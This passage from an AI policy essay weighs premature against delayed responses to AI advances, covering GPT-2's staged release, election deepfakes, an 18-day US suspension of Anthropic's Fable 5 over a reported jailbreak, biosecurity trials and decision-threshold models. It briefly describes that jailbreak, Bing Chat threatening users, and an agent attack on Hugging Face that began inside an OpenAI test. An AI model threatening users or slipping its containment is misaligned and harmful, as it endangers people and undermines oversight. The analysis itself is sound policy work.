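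But the United States had already done some of this preparation, and it was not enough. The Trahan–Obernolte draft was public five weeks before the attack, and Thune and Klobuchar were building on a bill that a committee had approved in the previous Congress. The Biden administration had created an AI Safety Institute, which now tests models under another name, but a government that loses interest can weaken such an office. Congress never gave the institute a basis in law, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* explains. The June draft would have done so, with $100 million a year. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) expects lawmakers to ask how two name changes and recent changes in leadership and staff have affected the institute's capacity and independence.

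### How much of the delay was disbelief

The table breaks down the delays in these cases. The recognition figures are rough upper limits. The delay for each state law starts when the law was proposed, so it leaves out any earlier disbelief.

| Case | Total delay | Recognition lag at most | Main cause of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| US safety bill, from Mythos Preview to December 2026 | 8 months, no law | 5 months | Trump's opposition, the election, lobbying, the dispute over state laws |
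| EU response to the July attack, up to the Dublin meeting | 4 months, no new rule | A few weeks | Fear of losing ground to other countries |
| EU scientific panel, from the Act's adoption | 2 years | None | Staffing, budget, changed priorities |
| First EU leaders' discussion, from von der Leyen's speech | 11 months or more | Possibly all | Unclear |
| California's law | 12 months (23 from the first bill) | Not counted | One veto, then ordinary procedure |
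| New York's law | 22 months | Not counted | Ordinary procedure and time to prepare |
| Utah's bill | Failed | None apparent | White House opposition |

The five months for the US bill run from April to early September, when many lawmakers were still thinking mainly about data centres. Late recognition probably caused less delay than that, because some of them knew the evidence and chose to wait for the election. Even if every member had accepted the evidence in April, Trump could still have vetoed the bill, and its sponsors would still have had to settle what happened to state laws.

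Accepting the advance earlier would have helped Brussels more with staff than with rules. The Commission knew from the day the Act passed that it needed a scientific panel, and it could have appointed one in 2025 without having to persuade anyone of anything new. Closing the exemption for testing would have required evidence that did not exist in 2024, and after July 2026 it required a willingness to act before the United States did. The leaders are the most likely to have recognised the advance late, but nobody has published the minutes or private advice that would show what they believed in 2025.

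## What premature alarm has cost

Officials who hesitate over AI can point to warnings that proved wrong and precautions that did more harm than good. Hindsight distorts these cases too, because people easily convince themselves that a danger that never came was never likely. Judging them fairly requires considering what the people who raised the alarm knew at the time and what their precautions stopped others from doing.

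### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, but withheld the full model and published only the smallest of four versions. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company had in mind: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and automated spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). The company called its decision an experiment and said it was "not sure" the decision was right.

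Over the next nine months OpenAI released the larger versions one at a time and studied how people might misuse them. In effect it was trying to create an adaptation buffer. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of news stories that the three larger versions had written.

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | no score published |
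| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The last increase in GPT-2's size added only 0.19 points to its credibility score, which is one reason OpenAI gave for releasing the full model. Its articles were still convincing. In an earlier test, 72% of one group of readers found them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples.

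OpenAI also looked for misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that the company found people discussing misuse, but they showed little technical understanding, and it found no code, documentation or working tools. The discussion had died down by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of the announcement had prompted it, so the warning may have drawn the attention of the people it was about. They could not rule out misuse by governments, which are much harder to monitor.

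The danger was real. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing and got it to produce consistent propaganda for four ideologies. But there was no sign that anyone outside a laboratory was doing this.

Holding GPT-2 back did some harm, though probably not much. OpenAI had to negotiate at length with each outside group that wanted to study the larger versions. Other researchers spent time and money rebuilding the model. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI they had done so, and that month two students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show it was feasible. For the last three months of the delay, anyone who wanted to misuse a model like GPT-2 could download the students' version.

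One of the two students, Vanya Cohen, said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because such models are the best tools for spotting their own output. Solaiman and colleagues' results partly support him. Detectors trained on text from the large versions worked well on text from the small ones, but those trained on text from the small versions did worse on text from the large ones. But OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples from each of the four versions in May, so researchers could train a detector on the full model's text without having the model.

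OpenAI also lost some goodwill. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the reaction of academics in the field as largely negative, with some claiming the company only wanted publicity. The digital rights group EFF criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. Others defended the company. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient, argued that developers have to consider what people will do with the models they release.

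Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director in 2019, writes in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024) that every misuse OpenAI listed for GPT-2 did happen, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later, and with less effect than he had expected. In his view, the most disruptive use of language models was filling the internet with poor writing to make money, which OpenAI had not listed. He suspects that there would have been fewer copies of GPT-2 if OpenAI had simply published it, since some people built theirs to prove the company wrong. By his rough figures, a model that cost $50,000 to $100,000 to train in 2019 cost $250 to $500 in 2024, so nobody could have kept it scarce for long.

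Clark was at Anthropic by then, and he uses the episode to argue against licensing AI developers, which would have affected his employer. But he is criticising his own decision, so his account of the facts is probably reliable. Given the evidence available in early 2019, OpenAI was right that models like GPT-2 would make convincing text cheap to produce, but it had too little evidence to expect serious harm soon. Clark admits that OpenAI had not run an experiment for each misuse it named. The precaution was modest and easy to reverse, and for nine months it denied the public a tool that few people needed.

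Others copied the method with mixed results. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and meant to release the model itself later, but someone leaked it after 12 days.

### The advice to stop training radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton made a different kind of mistake in 2016, because he expected the technology to be good rather than dangerous. He told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

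Medical schools and hospitals ignored him, and the demand for radiologists grew. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year, that vacancy rates were at an all-time high, and that average pay had reached $520,000, up 48% since 2015. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists put the 2024 shortfall of consultant radiologists at 29%.

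If the United States had followed the advice, it would have had about 5,000 fewer radiologists by 2026. Radiologists there train for about five years after medical school, so the losses would have begun around 2022, at roughly 1,000 a year. Reopening the programmes in 2026 would not have produced any new radiologists until 2031. An institution can start using a good AI tool within months, but it needs years to replace people it did not train. Advice to stop training people therefore needs much stronger evidence than advice to buy software.

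Hinton had little such evidence. Computers had become very good at recognising objects in photographs, but hardly any hospital had tested AI on the range of scans that a radiologist reads. He also equated the job with reading images. Mousa cites a study that found radiologists spent only 36% of their time on this, and the rest on work such as supervising scans and talking to patients and other doctors. Faster reading can also lead doctors to order more scans.

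In 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The Swedish breast screening trial supports him on the direction, since AI cut the number of readings by 44%, but radiologists still read the scans.

His remark may still have done some harm. In a survey of British medical students published in 2020, 49% said AI made them less likely to consider radiology. Their views had many sources, and other applicants may have taken the places they gave up, so the remark's effect on staffing is unknown. Most of the harm the remark could have caused never happened, because nobody with the power to close a training programme believed it.

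### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

About half the world's population could vote in national elections in 2023 and 2024, the first large round of elections since AI tools for making images, voices and video became easy to use. Many people expected deepfakes, AI-made media that show people saying or doing things they did not, to mislead voters on a large scale. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world and said AI was amplifying it.

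Researchers who counted AI fakes in recent elections found few that spread widely. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, found 16 during the UK general election of July 2024 and 11 in that summer's European and French elections combined. It had earlier identified AI interference in only 19 of 112 national elections held or due since January 2023.

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case from 2024 that WIRED had collected worldwide. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. For example, a candidate in California who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used an AI copy of it to speak to voters, and journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals.

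For each of the other 39 cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what the same deception would have cost without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or an impersonator. None would have cost more than a few hundred dollars. They also cite a News Literacy Project count, which found that misleading material made without AI, such as an ordinary video with words cut out, was seven times as common in the US election as AI-made material. They argue that false stories mostly reach people who already agree with them, so making more of them changes few votes.

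WIRED's list is probably incomplete, although a similar list by the German Marshall Fund, which covers a few more months, has only 133 entries. Neither list could include fakes that circulated only in private messages. The cost comparison also looks at one fake at a time, but AI saves the most money when somebody wants thousands, each for a different reader. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that getting people to see the fakes is harder than making them, and that AI had not made distribution much cheaper. This may become less true if voters get more of their news from chatbots.

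By then many legislatures had acted. The R Street Institute's *Voters Should Prepare for AI Deepfakes Targeting Election Process* counted 20 American states with laws on AI-made election misinformation, 15 of them passed in 2024. Most require a label, while California, Minnesota and Texas ban some material outright. A man who had used AI to make a parody of Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate for president, challenged California's ban. A federal judge suspended the ban, then struck it down in August 2025 because it restricted free speech. He also struck down a companion law that would have required large platforms to remove or label such fakes.

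California thus paid to draft and defend laws that protected nobody, and for a time satirists had to worry about being sued. The warnings may also have done wider harm. *Don't Panic Yet*, a paper on the 2023 and 2024 elections, argues that politicians' willingness to lie mattered far more than AI. It also warns that alarmist talk about AI could lead to poor policy and reduce trust in democracy. If voters believe that any recording may be fake, a politician caught on a genuine one can more easily deny it.

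Those who predicted a flood of fakes had reason to doubt it at the time. People had expressed the same fears before the 2020 US election and again when Meta released its LLaMA model in 2023, and Kapoor and Narayanan had explained before the 2024 elections why they expected little effect. But it was sensible to prepare for a first election with widely available AI tools. In January 2024, a robocall used a copy of President Biden's voice to tell people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission could fine the man responsible $6 million because existing rules prohibited such calls, with or without AI.

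### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The US government took the costliest precaution among these cases. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but had safeguards that passed requests on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to vetted users such as security teams.

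Three days later, on a Friday evening, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, explains that Anthropic could not reliably tell foreigners from Americans while they were using the models, so it switched both off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

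The department did not publish its reasons. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) adds that a "trusted partner" had found the jailbreak, and that CNN identified the partner as Amazon, which also sells access to Anthropic's models.

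Anthropic had seen a demonstration of the method and thought it trivial. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Pulls Back Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Models* (2026), the company said the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. It had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any trick. Before the launch, Anthropic, outside organisations and the US government itself had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards, and nobody had found a method that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks. The company said that if the government held every developer to this standard, no new leading model could go on sale.

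The seriousness of the jailbreak depends on how much it let an attacker do that free or cheap tools did not. If Anthropic described it correctly, that was almost nothing. But the company was judging its own product, and it had filed the first papers for a sale of shares 11 days before the order. It could also describe only the demonstration it had seen. A model asked to fix a program's flaws must first find them, as an attacker would, so a more skilled person might have got further with the same approach. The government could have settled this by having an independent body compare Fable 5, with the jailbreak, against other public models. If it did, nobody has published the result.

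On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he lifted the controls. In a letter quoted in Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, he said Anthropic had promised to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on standards for future models. Neither side explained what had changed technically. Fable 5 began to return on 1 July. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 came back only for vetted organisations in the United States, so any foreign security team that had been using it would have waited longer.

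The interruption hurt defenders as well as ordinary customers. For two weeks the vetted teams lost Anthropic's best tool for finding flaws, while attackers could already do much of the same work with open models. *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), from the Estonian site am.ee, reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, pointed out that British customers had lost access too and linked this to a country's need for its own technology. Foreign companies now know that an American order can cut them off overnight from a model they rely on. Under similar pressure, OpenAI at first released GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners that the administration had approved.

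Some critics said the suspension gave Chinese developers of open models time to catch up. The developers probably gained little, because the order stopped people from using two models but did not stop Anthropic from developing new ones. The suspension also lasted only 18 days, while open models trailed by 4 to 7 months on hacking tasks.

On the published evidence, the order was out of proportion to the danger, though it might seem more proportionate if the government released what Amazon found. Officials may also have thought a temporary suspension was the safer mistake because they could reverse it, whereas an attack on a hospital or power company could do permanent damage. That reasoning would justify a short pause while experts ran the comparison. It is harder to justify taking 18 days over the comparison, or including Mythos 5 in the order, since Anthropic had never offered that model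 to the public and it lacked the safeguards the jailbreak was said to defeat.

### Novices in the laboratory

The fear that AI will help untrained people make biological weapons rests largely on written tests, in which leading models outperform experts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest public randomised trial of whether the models' knowledge helps people do laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic code. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others only the internet.

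Only four people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it, a result far short of what experts had forecast. But with so few successes, the trial would probably not have detected even a doubling of the success rate, so the result is weak evidence that AI gives no help.

The other results slightly favour AI. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of a task. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made success anywhere from a quarter less likely to more than twice as likely. Because they did this pooling after seeing the data, the estimate is better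 treated as a reason for another trial than as a finding.

The trial also does not settle what newer models can do, because the participants used models from mid-2025 and AI has improved a great deal since then. Models that can look at a photograph of a failed experiment and explain what went wrong might help a beginner more than written advice does. And the trial provides no evidence about trained scientists, who already have the manual skills that novices lack and may need only the knowledge.

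Companies had acted before the results came in. In May 2025 Anthropic put stronger safeguards against biological misuse on its Claude Opus 4 model as a precaution, while saying that it had not established that the model needed them. The decision was reasonable, because nobody had yet run a trial of this size and the written tests were the best evidence available. But the safeguards also blocked harmless questions from students and researchers. For Fable 5, Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered safeguards on any subject, and that in those cases users got an answer from a weaker model. It also acknowledged complaints that the safeguards were too broad. An occasional weaker answer is a small loss for most people, but a working biologist might get one several times a day.

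### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

A premature alarm could also do harm later if it leads people to ignore a correct one. The best evidence on this comes from tornado warnings, because forecasters issue many of them and can check each one within the hour. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms.

The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, comparing places where different shares of the warnings had been false and allowing for other differences, such as the strength of the storm. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation between places), a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people than expected and injured 14% to 32% more. The share of false alarms mattered about as much as the length of notice that people got.

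Later surveys have not clearly confirmed the explanation. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter, as Simmons and Sutter's result would suggest, but also that people had little idea how often their local warnings were wrong. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern states and found no link between the local share of false alarms and whether people took shelter. Simmons and Sutter's evidence seems stronger because it comes from casualties in real storms, while surveys depend on what people remember or expect to do. But Simmons and Sutter could not observe why people died, and places with many false alarms may differ in ways they had no data on, such as the number of people in mobile homes with nowhere safe to go.

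The results carry over to AI only loosely. People in a tornado area may hear several warnings a year about the same kind of danger and learn from each one. Warnings about AI concern many different dangers, often have no date, and come from people with different interests. No one has measured whether the GPT-2 announcement made people more sceptical of what OpenAI said afterwards. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in 2026, though, critics suspected a publicity stunt, as they had in 2019, but this time independent testers found the model was a real advance.

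Critics of warnings about AI catastrophe also argue that these warnings draw attention away from harms AI is already doing, such as discrimination and misinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Some people read headlines saying that AI could be catastrophic, some read about its present harms and some about its benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. Every group was much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

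The experiments are good evidence against a simple trade-off in people's minds. But they measured the effect of a few headlines on one occasion, so they could not show what happens after years of warnings that do not come true. They also did not test legislators, who have limited days to pass bills and must choose between subjects even if they worry about all of them.

### Alarms that people heeded

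An alarm can also look false because people heeded it, and the best-known example is the Year 2000 bug. Many old programs stored a year as two digits, so they would have read "00" as 1900 and made mistakes with ages, interest payments and expiry dates. Governments and companies spent between $300 billion and $600 billion worldwide on finding and correcting the faulty code, according to a widely quoted estimate by the research firm Gartner. On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the danger had been a myth.

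They had some grounds for this, since countries such as Italy that had prepared much less than the United States or Britain also had few problems. But those countries tended to rely less on old, custom-built programs and could use fixes that software makers elsewhere had already written, so the comparison is imperfect.

The Y2K fault was real. Before making repairs, engineers set the clocks on test systems forward to 2000, and some of the systems failed. A few faults still got through. In early 2000, a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results on their risk of having a child with Down's syndrome. The repairs therefore prevented some harm, but nobody knows whether they were worth the hundreds of billions spent, because no comparable country left all its old programs unrepaired.

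The same doubt applies to the AI cases. GPT-2 is the easiest to judge. OpenAI eventually released the full model, and Clark found that serious misuse came only with better systems, so the delay probably prevented little. Election deepfakes are harder to judge. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of people who make political content, found that many used AI openly because they feared legal trouble or damage to their reputation. Some of that fear may have come from the laws and warnings of 2024. If so, the alarm helped produce the low counts that later made it look mistaken.

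If attackers never exploit the Fable 5 jailbreak, outsiders will not know whether the suspension helped. The engineers of the 1990s could show which programs had failed before they repaired them, but neither the Commerce Department nor Anthropic has published what the jailbreak could do in June or after the controls ended.

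## Deciding when to act on uncertain evidence

Officials usually have to decide whether to act on a reported AI advance before anyone can tell them if it is real. The better choice depends on how likely the advance is to be real and how much worse it would be to ignore a real advance than to act on a false one. If ignoring a real advance would be much worse, an official can have good reason to act even when the advance is probably not real.

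### The threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the advance is real, *C* the cost of acting if it is not, and *L* the extra loss from waiting if it is. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C* and waiting has an expected cost of *pL*. Acting is therefore better when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If waiting on a real advance does 20 times as much harm as acting on a false one, acting is worthwhile once the probability that the advance is real exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. A government could then act on 21 reports of advances, be wrong about 20 and break even. If waiting does only twice as much harm, the threshold is 1/3, or about 33%, and the government breaks even with two mistakes for each success.

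*L* includes only the loss the action would have prevented. Suppose a measure costs £1 million and prevents £21 million of harm if the danger is real. Then *L* is £20 million and the threshold is 5%. If the measure stops only a tenth of that harm, *L* falls to £1.1 million and the threshold rises to 48%. So an official who is sure of the danger but has only a weak remedy may do better to wait.

People also disagree about *p*. In 2022 superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Mathematical Olympiad gold as early as it did, and specialists gave it 8.6%. With a threshold of 5%, only the specialists' estimate would have supported acting. A cheaper version of the measure can sometimes remove the need to settle the disagreement. If it gave the same protection at a tenth of the cost, the threshold would fall to about 0.5%, and both groups' estimates would support acting.

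### Rough values from real decisions

Curl's maintainers had good figures for two of the three quantities. Checking a report took three or four people at least half an hour, so *C* was about two hours, and in mid-2025 about one report in 20 described a real vulnerability. At that rate, reading every report was worthwhile if missing a real one would have done more harm than losing 38 hours of work. If each check took four people three hours, the threshold would be 228 hours. Any estimate of the harm from an unfixed flaw in a program with billions of copies is a guess, but the harm could easily exceed that threshold.

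In breast screening, the losses from acting too early and too late are hard to compare. If Sweden had adopted the software early and it had missed cancers, there might have been 29 more interval cancers a month. If it worked, each month of waiting wasted about 1,500 hours of radiologists' time. Someone who thinks one such cancer is as bad as losing 500 hours of that time would need to be 91% sure the software worked before adopting it, which supports finishing the trial. At 50 hours, the threshold is about half. These thresholds leave out any benefit from finding cancers earlier, which would lower both.

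The figures on biological weapons are the weakest. Experts estimated that if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, model safeguards and checks on orders for synthetic DNA would cut the yearly risk of a major epidemic by 0.85 percentage points. This would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year. If a government values preventing each death at $1 million and the measures cost $50 million a year (both guesses), the threshold for acting is 6%. If the experts overestimated the effect tenfold, the threshold is 59%. An overestimate is plausible, because a later group of forecasters gave no higher estimate of the risk after AI had matched top virologists.

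Closing radiology training programmes would have needed far more certainty. If Hinton was wrong, hospitals would have lacked thousands of doctors for years. If he was right, keeping the programmes open would have meant training some people for work that AI could do, and many of them could have moved to other branches of medicine. If the shortage would be four times as bad as the unneeded training, which is again a guess, closing the programmes would be justified only if the chance that Hinton was right was above 80%.

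### Keeping options open

The threshold rule assumes a single decision, but officials can often wait, learn more and decide again. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analyses this for the decision whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much people will value it undeveloped. Developers can build later, but nobody can restore the wilderness, so preserving it has an extra value that a simple comparison of costs and benefits leaves out. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later found a similar value in a firm's option to delay an investment, and *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how the two ideas relate.

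Suppose a company has a new AI model with an 80% chance of being harmless. Over ten years, a harmless model would bring £10 million of benefit a year, while a harmful one would do £30 million of net damage a year. A year of testing or use would show whether the model is harmful.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = £20 million |
| Test for a year, then publish only if harmless | 0.8 × 90 = £72 million |
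| Offer the model now on the company's own servers, and switch it off if harmful | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 30 = £74 million |

Publishing now is better than never publishing, but much worse than waiting a year. If the company waited and learned nothing, publishing would be worth only £18 million, so the information gained by waiting is worth £54 million. If the company can withdraw the model, waiting loses its advantage, and the best choice is to offer it immediately.

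Arrow and Fisher's reasoning, often used to support caution about new technology, can also support caution about new rules because, as the OECD points out, the costs of a policy can be irreversible too. A regulator who fears that a company will publish dangerous weights keeps more options open by acting early, while a ministry considering closing a training programme does so by waiting. Laws are partly reversible, because legislatures can repeal them but often don't.

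### When slower adoption is better

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one whose output grows faster. A disaster occurs if the new technology turns out to have very harmful uses. The damage is then proportional to how capable the technology has become, and some of the sectors using it cannot switch back.

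Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. If people initially think there is a 50% chance that a disaster is coming, and a coming disaster has a 10% chance of striking each year, their estimate falls to about 26% after ten years without one and 11% after twenty. The best approach is therefore to adopt the technology gradually, starting in the sectors where it could do least damage, and to speed up once a disaster looks unlikely.

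A sector should switch to a new technology when this year's gain exceeds the product of three numbers: the chance of a disaster this year, the chance of being unable to switch back, and the loss from being stuck. Suppose the old technology produces 100 a year and the new one 125, so the gain is 25. The chance of a disaster is 1% a year, and the sector would then have a 50% chance of being stuck. After a disaster, the new technology's harm would exceed the value of its output by 62.5 a year. People discount the future at 5% a year, and the old technology's output grows by 1% a year.

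- If the new technology grows by 2% a year, being stuck would cost about 4,583 in today's terms. The expected loss is 0.01 × 0.5 × 4,583 = 22.9, so the sector should switch.
- If it grows by 3% a year, being stuck would cost 5,625. The expected loss is 28.1, so the sector should wait.

Faster growth favours slower adoption, because the damage grows along with the technology. A short delay also matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. In the early years, however, faster growth widens the new technology's lead over the old one, which can favour adopting it sooner.

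Acemoglu and Lensman caution that their conclusions depend on their assumptions. They assume that damage after a disaster would exceed the technology's benefits, and that people learn about the danger equally fast however many sectors use it. But some faults are easier to find in use, such as the too-low wind speeds in ECMWF's AI hurricane forecasts. If people can learn about a technology only by using it, waiting has little value and limited use is better.

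If a sector can always switch back, the expected loss is zero and it should adopt the technology as soon as it is better. Slow adoption is therefore easier to criticise for a weather model than for chatbots in secondary schools, which Acemoglu and Lensman suggest might be impossible to remove. They also find that companies adopt too quickly when they do not bear all the damage. A separate tax for each sector could correct this, but if that is impractical, they suggest keeping the technology out of the sectors where it could do the most harm until a disaster looks unlikely.

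### Does a high standard of evidence cause delay?

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that requiring strong evidence before regulating AI can prevent people from collecting that evidence, because companies hold much of it and have reason to keep it private. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and a record without accidents can mislead. For example, the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986.

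Casper and colleagues also point to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which used calls for more research to delay regulation for years. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who later called a demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". The comparison is a good reason to check who is asking for more evidence, but it does little to justify rejecting the request, because people mostly remember the cases where the danger was real.

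Their more useful argument distinguishes rules about what developers may do from rules about how developers work. They accept that poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone the first kind, such as a ban on some use of AI. The second kind, such as a duty to register models or report incidents, produces evidence, so poor evidence is a reason to adopt these rules sooner. They list 15 measures of this kind, including outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, Britain and the United States had fully adopted only one, a government institute for AI.

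Casper and colleagues answer the objection that these duties are burdensome by noting that leading developers have already promised to carry out several of them. They accept that the information might lead to stricter rules, but argue that this would happen only if it persuaded policymakers. Small developers might find the paperwork harder than large companies would, which is a reason to limit most duties to the strongest models.

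The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. In the article that Casper and colleagues criticise most, 17 researchers ask for strong evidence before "highly committal policy". Under the threshold rule, such a policy needs a higher probability because its *C* is high, whereas a reporting duty has a low *C* and needs only a low probability. The dispute is then mainly about which measures have a low *C*. A measure that its supporters put in that group may lead to one with a high *C*, and critics can reasonably count part of the later measure's *C* towards the first.

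### Resilience and extraordinary measures

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give those hidden costs a lot of weight. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe three features of an extraordinary government intervention. It restricts an activity before any harm has occurred, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. A measure needs a stronger justification the more of these features it has, and the order that shut down Fable 5 had all three.

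They would rather invest in resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. Like Toner, they think controls can hold back an AI capability only temporarily, in their view for a few months at most. To hold it back longer, a government would need ever more power over what people may build and publish. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

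Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and the response was better testing, rewards for reporting flaws and faster patching rather than limits on who could own a computer. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the change was painful and that government help might have reduced the harm. For biological weapons, they recommend checking DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials, which would also help against attackers who do not use AI.

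The main weakness of relying on resilience is that it takes time to build. Organisations take a median of 43 days to fix flaws that attackers are known to use, and many schools and hospitals have few security staff. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that governments have been slow to invest, partly because resilience needs many agencies to cooperate, whereas a president can act alone to restrict a company. A few months of restricted access could still be valuable if defenders used them, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that early government testing might give defenders this time.

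Resilience is also a poor answer to an accident like the attack on Hugging Face, which began inside an OpenAI test. A law on how developers contain their agents would restrict those responsible for the danger, and a legislature could pass it through the normal process. Even by Narayanan and Kapoor's criteria, such a law would not need an unusually strong justification, especially now that an attack has happened.

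### Preparing to regulate

In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI propose that governments regulate AI lightly now while preparing to regulate it well later. They start from the possibility that within ten years AI could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knows which rules this would require, but governments will need skilled staff, secure ways to handle information and adaptable legal powers, all of which take years to establish. Winter and Bullock want governments to spend almost without limit on these preparations while avoiding measures that slow innovation.

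Winter and Bullock argue that even if there is a 95% chance that the money is wasted, a 5% chance of some benefit would justify the spending "a thousand times over in expectation". That would require a benefit 20,000 times the cost. In a 2026 report, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the US government's testing centre. A 5% chance of benefit would justify that budget a thousand times over only if the benefit were worth $1.68 trillion. To break even, the benefit would need to be worth only $1.68 billion, which is much easier to believe. The case for a well-funded testing centre is therefore strong without Winter and Bullock's largest claims, but the case for spending "almost without limit" depends on them.

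One objection is that a government with more power to regulate AI will be more likely to use it badly. Winter and Bullock answer that elected officials should supervise the agencies, and that testing and hiring are hard to abuse. They deliberately do not recommend wider emergency powers, because a government can use those to punish a company it dislikes. The Fable 5 order supports this distinction, since the government already had the legal power to shut the model down, but the public had no independent assessment of whether a shutdown was necessary.

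Others say that private auditors could do most of the work. Winter and Bullock expect private bodies to have a large role, but the government would still have to license and supervise them. A harder problem is that a later government can neglect the capacity an earlier one built, as the changes at the US testing centre suggest. A law and a guaranteed budget would make such neglect more difficult.

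The Institute for Progress report responds to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to prepare ways to control the pace of automated AI research. The institute thinks companies are making progress towards full automation, but the size of the danger is unclear. It does not think a slowdown is necessary yet, and recommends steps that would be worthwhile even if the danger proves small.

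### Low-regret steps and triggers

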